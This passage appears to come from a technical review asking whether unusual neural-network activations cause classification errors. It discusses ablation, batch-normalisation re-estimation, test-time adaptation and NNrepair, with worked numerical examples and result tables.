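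Hidden states can also contain a right answer that the model fails to give. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied hidden states from two models' reasoning on school mathematics problems into a new run where the model had to answer directly. This often produced the right answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. Some wrong answers are therefore failures to use information the model already has, much like the overthinking that Kaya and colleagues found in image networks.

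### Transfer to other tasks

Users rarely have thousands of labelled errors for a new task, so a learned error signature is much more useful if it carries over across tasks. Eusebi and colleagues fit a separate predictor for each model and dataset. In preliminary tests, they trained a predictor on four datasets and applied it to the fifth. It beat softmax confidence for only some combinations of model and dataset.

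*The geometries of truth are orthogonal across tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025) reports a similar finding. Many predictors separate true from false answers along one direction in the hidden states, and the directions for different tasks were largely at right angles. For example, in a hidden state with two neurons, if errors on one task lie toward (1, 0) and errors on another toward (0, 1), a predictor trained on the first task uses only the first neuron, which carries no information about errors on the second task.

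Liang and colleagues are more optimistic. They ranked solutions to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by their closeness to the average success from mathematics. Voting among the 16 closest solutions instead of all 64 raised accuracy by 3.0 points for Polaris and 1.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but did not improve it for Nemotron. However, Polaris's closest solution was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a solution picked at random. Little of the signal seems to have carried over from mathematics.

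### Larger and newer models

The largest models in these studies have 72 billion parameters, and there appear to be no published results for larger ones. CLUE and the clinical study used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot record the hidden states of the leading commercial models, so only the companies that run those models could test them this way.

The evidence on model size is mixed within the range studied. Eusebi and colleagues found an average gain over softmax confidence of 5.8 points for the four models with at least 67 billion parameters and 6.1 points for the five smaller ones. This suggests that the signal does not weaken with size, at least when the predictor learns from labelled errors. Johnston and colleagues, who measured departures, found that detection was worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B. They say further experiments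 are needed to show whether this is a general trend or specific to these two models.

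## Whether changing the activations changes the errors

When errors and unusual activations occur together, the unusual activations may be causing the errors. A difficult input may instead cause both, for example when blur erases the loop of a handwritten 6 and weakens the activations. The two may also coincide by chance in one test set. Researchers can test these explanations by altering the activations and counting the errors.

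If departures from the usual activation range cause errors, returning the activations of misclassified inputs to that range should correct some answers, and pushing the activations of correctly classified inputs out of it should produce new errors. If a difficult input causes both the departure and the error, returning the activations to their usual range should not help, because the erased loop is still missing from the input. If the two coincide by chance, removing the departure should not change the error rate, and the correlation should disappear on new data.

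Pushing activations out of range is the weaker test because the network computes its answer from its hidden states, so a large enough change can alter the answer whichever explanation is true. Adding noise to the image, as Pardo and colleagues did, has the further problem of removing detail from the input.

The effect also depends on which activations change. The toy network's out-of-distribution input (20, 19) has the hidden state (1, 0, 38). Replacing 38 with 2 gives the state of an ordinary class-A input, but the answer stays A and the confidence stays 0.88. Swapping the first two values of (1, 0, 2) gives (0, 1, 2), which is also an ordinary state, but the answer changes from A to B.

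### Switching neurons off

In an *ablation*, researchers disable part of a trained network and measure how much its performance drops. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They disabled individual neurons, or whole filters in convolutional layers, by setting their incoming weights and biases to zero. Disabling a small share of a layer barely affected accuracy, so they report results for disabling a random half.

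The intact Kuzushiji network was 95.3% accurate. Disabling half the filters in its first convolutional layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one class of character and by only 0.4 points for another.

The toy network shows how this can happen. Switching off its first neuron changes the state of (2, 1) from (1, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 2), which removes the evidence for class A and leaves the two class scores tied. The new state is not a departure from the usual states, since the ordinary input (1.5, 1.5) also produces it. The class-B input (1, 2) is unaffected because the first neuron was already off for that input.

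Meyes and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations at each layer to see where the classes overlapped. For each test image, they calculated the share of its six nearest neighbours on the map that belonged to the same class. Ablation barely changed this share in the hidden layers. The classes overlapped noticeably only in the output layer, where the misclassified images no longer formed separate clusters.

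Meyes and colleagues conclude that ablation leads to misclassification by making classes overlap. But the output layer's ten values are the class scores, so an overlap there is largely the misclassification itself rather than a separate cause of it.

The result for the hidden layers is more informative. Ablation destroys information, which could explain the errors even if unusual activations played no role. But if much information about the class had disappeared, the classes should have mixed in the hidden layers too. Perhaps the activations still separated the classes but no longer suited the weights of the later layers. Retraining only the output layer would help test this, because new output weights could correct a mismatch but could not restore lost information. The study does not include that test, and a two-dimensional map can hide the loss of finer detail.

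Switching off a few particular neurons in the clothing network raised accuracy on one class, so an abnormal activation can also prevent errors. Switching off the most active or most class-specific neurons did not reliably reduce accuracy the most. An unusual activation in one of these neurons may therefore have little effect on the network's answer.

### Re-estimating the mean and variance

The reverse test brings activations back toward their usual range. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which standardise the activations $z$ of each channel (the output of one filter):

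$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

After training, the network uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ estimated from the training images. If fog weakens a channel's activations, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer match them, and the later layers receive numbers outside the range they were trained on.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore estimate the values again from the corrupted images. If $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the training mean and variance, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ come from $n$ corrupted images, the new values are

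$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{N+n}.$$

Here $w$ is the share given to the corrupted images. A larger $N$ makes the training values count for more, and they have no effect when $N = 0$. The method needs no labels and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on training images, but a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on foggy ones. An activation of 3 is above average for a foggy image. Normalizing it with the stored values gives (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, which a ReLU then replaces with zero. With $N = 0$, normalizing it with the new values gives (3 − 2)/1 = 1, which the ReLU passes to the next layer.

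ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Re-estimation lowered a ResNet-50's error rate on these images from 60.8% to 49.3%. All 25 networks that Schneider and colleagues took from a public library also improved. About 32 images were enough to produce most of the gain.

The images and weights stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the departure causes some of the errors. The same network misclassifies 23.9% of uncorrupted images, so corruption adds 36.9 percentage points of error, but re-estimation removes only 11.5 of these, or 31%. Schneider and colleagues write that changes in mean and variance can explain most of the loss of accuracy, which seems too strong for this network.

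They also measured how far each corruption shifted the means and variances. Larger shifts went with higher error rates, even after re-estimation. If the shift were the only cause of the added errors, correcting it should have removed this relation. A stronger corruption probably also erases more detail, making the input harder to classify, and this difficulty would contribute to both the shift and the errors.

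The table gives the ResNet-50's error rates on several kinds of image.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 60.8% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions shuffled together | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| Objects from another source (ObjectNet) | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong (ImageNet-A) | above 99% | above 99% |

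The method corrects only a shift that many images share. Shuffling the corruptions removed nearly all the gain, because an average over images with fog, noise and blur doesn't match any one of those corruptions.

Re-estimation did not help on ImageNet-A, the dataset whose errors are closest to ordinary misclassification. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the main problem with these images is the features the network has learned. On ordinary ImageNet test images, re-estimation at best performed as well as the stored values, so it does not reduce the network's ordinary errors.

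### Test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this kind of adjustment *test-time adaptation*. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, re-estimated the statistics on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10. The average error rate fell from 26.5% to 14.4% overall, and from 43.5% to 20.4% at the highest severity.

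Accuracy dropped in 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the network was already at least 90% accurate. There was almost no shift to correct, so the values estimated from a batch of 200 images were probably noisier than the stored ones. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a single network and kept no records for individual images, so many answers may have changed from right to wrong even where overall accuracy rose.

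Activations with the usual mean and variance can still have an unusual distribution. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) corrects the whole shape of the distribution by matching percentiles separately for each channel. For example, it replaces an activation halfway between the 60th and 61st percentiles of a corrupted batch with the value halfway between those percentiles in the training data.

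Matching percentiles reduced errors only slightly more than re-estimating means and variances. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the error rate was 80.6% without adaptation, 67.5% with re-estimated means and variances, and 66.3% with matched percentiles. The error rate remained high even though matching percentiles had brought each channel close to its usual distribution.

One reason may be that corruption changes how images rank by their activation of a neuron. Mehrbod and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that exact matching recovers the original activations if corruption preserves this order on each neuron. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 3 for three clean images, and 2, 4 and 9 for the corrupted versions. Matching restores 1, 2 and 3. But if the corrupted values are 4, 2 and 9, matching gives 2, 1 and 3. The first two images now have each other's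 activations, even though the set of values is the same as for the clean images.

The correction sometimes lowered accuracy. In a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which standardises each image separately, it cut accuracy on speckle noise from 57.7% to 50.1% but raised accuracy on glass blur from 21.2% to 36.9%.

Many newer methods also train some of the network's parameters on the test inputs, so they do not isolate the effect of the activations. One of them, TENT, adjusts the scale and shift that follow each normalisation to make the predictions more confident. This can fail badly, because a network can become confident by giving every image the same class. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that TENT was only 1.48% accurate on foggy images with a ResNet-50, compared with 45.55% for EATA, a version that selects which images to learn from.

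*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) attributes much of the instability to batch normalisation, whose estimates are poor when batches are small or mix several kinds of shift. Networks with other kinds of normalisation were more stable but sometimes collapsed too. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls relying on the batch size at test time unrealistic.

Corruption can also concentrate a network's predictions on a few classes even when the network hasn't been adapted. In *CAMA* (2026), the most common class made up 10% of a ConvNeXt network's predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images and 25% on corrupted ones. The paper's method reduced this share to 11% and raised accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%.

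*Mint* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C and the variance between classes in its activations. Both results fit the idea that corruption causes errors by moving the activations of different classes closer together. A general measure of departure may not capture this change.

The method in *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) raised a transformer's accuracy even on ImageNet-A, from 31.1% to 52.1%. It fine-tunes additional parameters, so the gain does not show that a return to usual activations corrected the answers.

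### Repairing a layer with activation patterns

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, change a layer's weights, using the on/off patterns of correctly classified inputs as targets. They first learn a pattern for each class that specifies whether some of the neurons should be on or off. When the network misclassifies a training image, they mark neurons whose states differ from the true class's pattern as suspicious.

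They then choose which connections into those neurons to change, preferring those that carry larger values for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. A constraint solver finds small weight changes that give the misclassified images the target pattern and preserve it for the correctly classified ones.

In their worked example, class-0 inputs have the pattern (off, on) in a layer of two neurons. The input (1.5, 2) belongs to class 0, but its pattern is (on, on) and the network assigns it to class 1. The sum for the first neuron is

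$$2 \times 2.5 - 1.5 \times 2.75 = 0.875.$$

Changing the weight from −1.5 to −1.9 lowers the sum to −0.225, which switches the neuron off and changes the answer to class 0. The two class scores were tied before the repair, so low confidence would also have revealed this error.

Another misclassified input in the example already has the same pattern as a correctly classified input of its true class, so a pattern-based repair has nothing to change. Usman and colleagues correct this error by changing an output weight. This *last-layer repair* uses the true labels rather than activation patterns as targets.

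The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for both kinds of repair. Poisoned images contain a small white square that the network learned to associate with one class from tampered training data.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Pattern-based repair | Last-layer repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weaker network | 96.34% | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, stronger network | 98.89% | +0.02 | 0.00 |
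| CIFAR-10 | 81.04% | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Poisoned MNIST | 10.38% | +1.81 | +45.56 |
| Poisoned CIFAR-10 | 15.89% | +0.81 | +3.77 |
| Adversarial MNIST | 28.37% | +3.87 | +10.40 |

The largest gain, 45.56 points, is therefore not evidence about activation patterns. On ordinary images, pattern-based repair corrected a net 20 of the weaker digit network's 366 errors, 2 of the stronger network's 111 and 3 of the CIFAR-10 network's 1,896. Usman and colleagues report the best of several ways of combining the repairs for different classes, so gains of two or three images could easily be luck. The repair for adversarial digits also lowered accuracy on normal digits by 4.15 points.

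Wrong patterns could still cause errors even though these gains are small. One set of weight changes has to work for all new images, and a change that corrects one image may harm another.

### Changing the activations of one input

Re-estimation can show that a shared shift causes errors across a batch, but it can't show why the network misclassified a particular image. Testing that would require changing the image's hidden state, and the result depends on the direction of the change.

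In the earlier single-neuron example, activations average −2 for class A and +2 for class B. A class-A input with an activation of 0.5 is misclassified as B with confidence 0.88. Moving the activation to 2 makes it typical of class B, but the answer is still wrong and its confidence rises to 0.9997. Moving it to −2 corrects the answer, but choosing that direction requires knowing the true class. Pattern-based repair has the same limitation when used as a causal test. Its targets depend on the true label, so a success could come from moving the activations toward the right class rather than from making them more typical.

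A better test would move the hidden states of ordinary images, both correctly classified and misclassified, toward typical activations without using their true labels. It would then compare the changes in the network's answers with those after random movements of the same size. None of the image studies described here did this. Sakib and colleagues steer individual predictions in their clinical study, but they choose which ones to steer by the shape of the path rather than its distance from typical activations.
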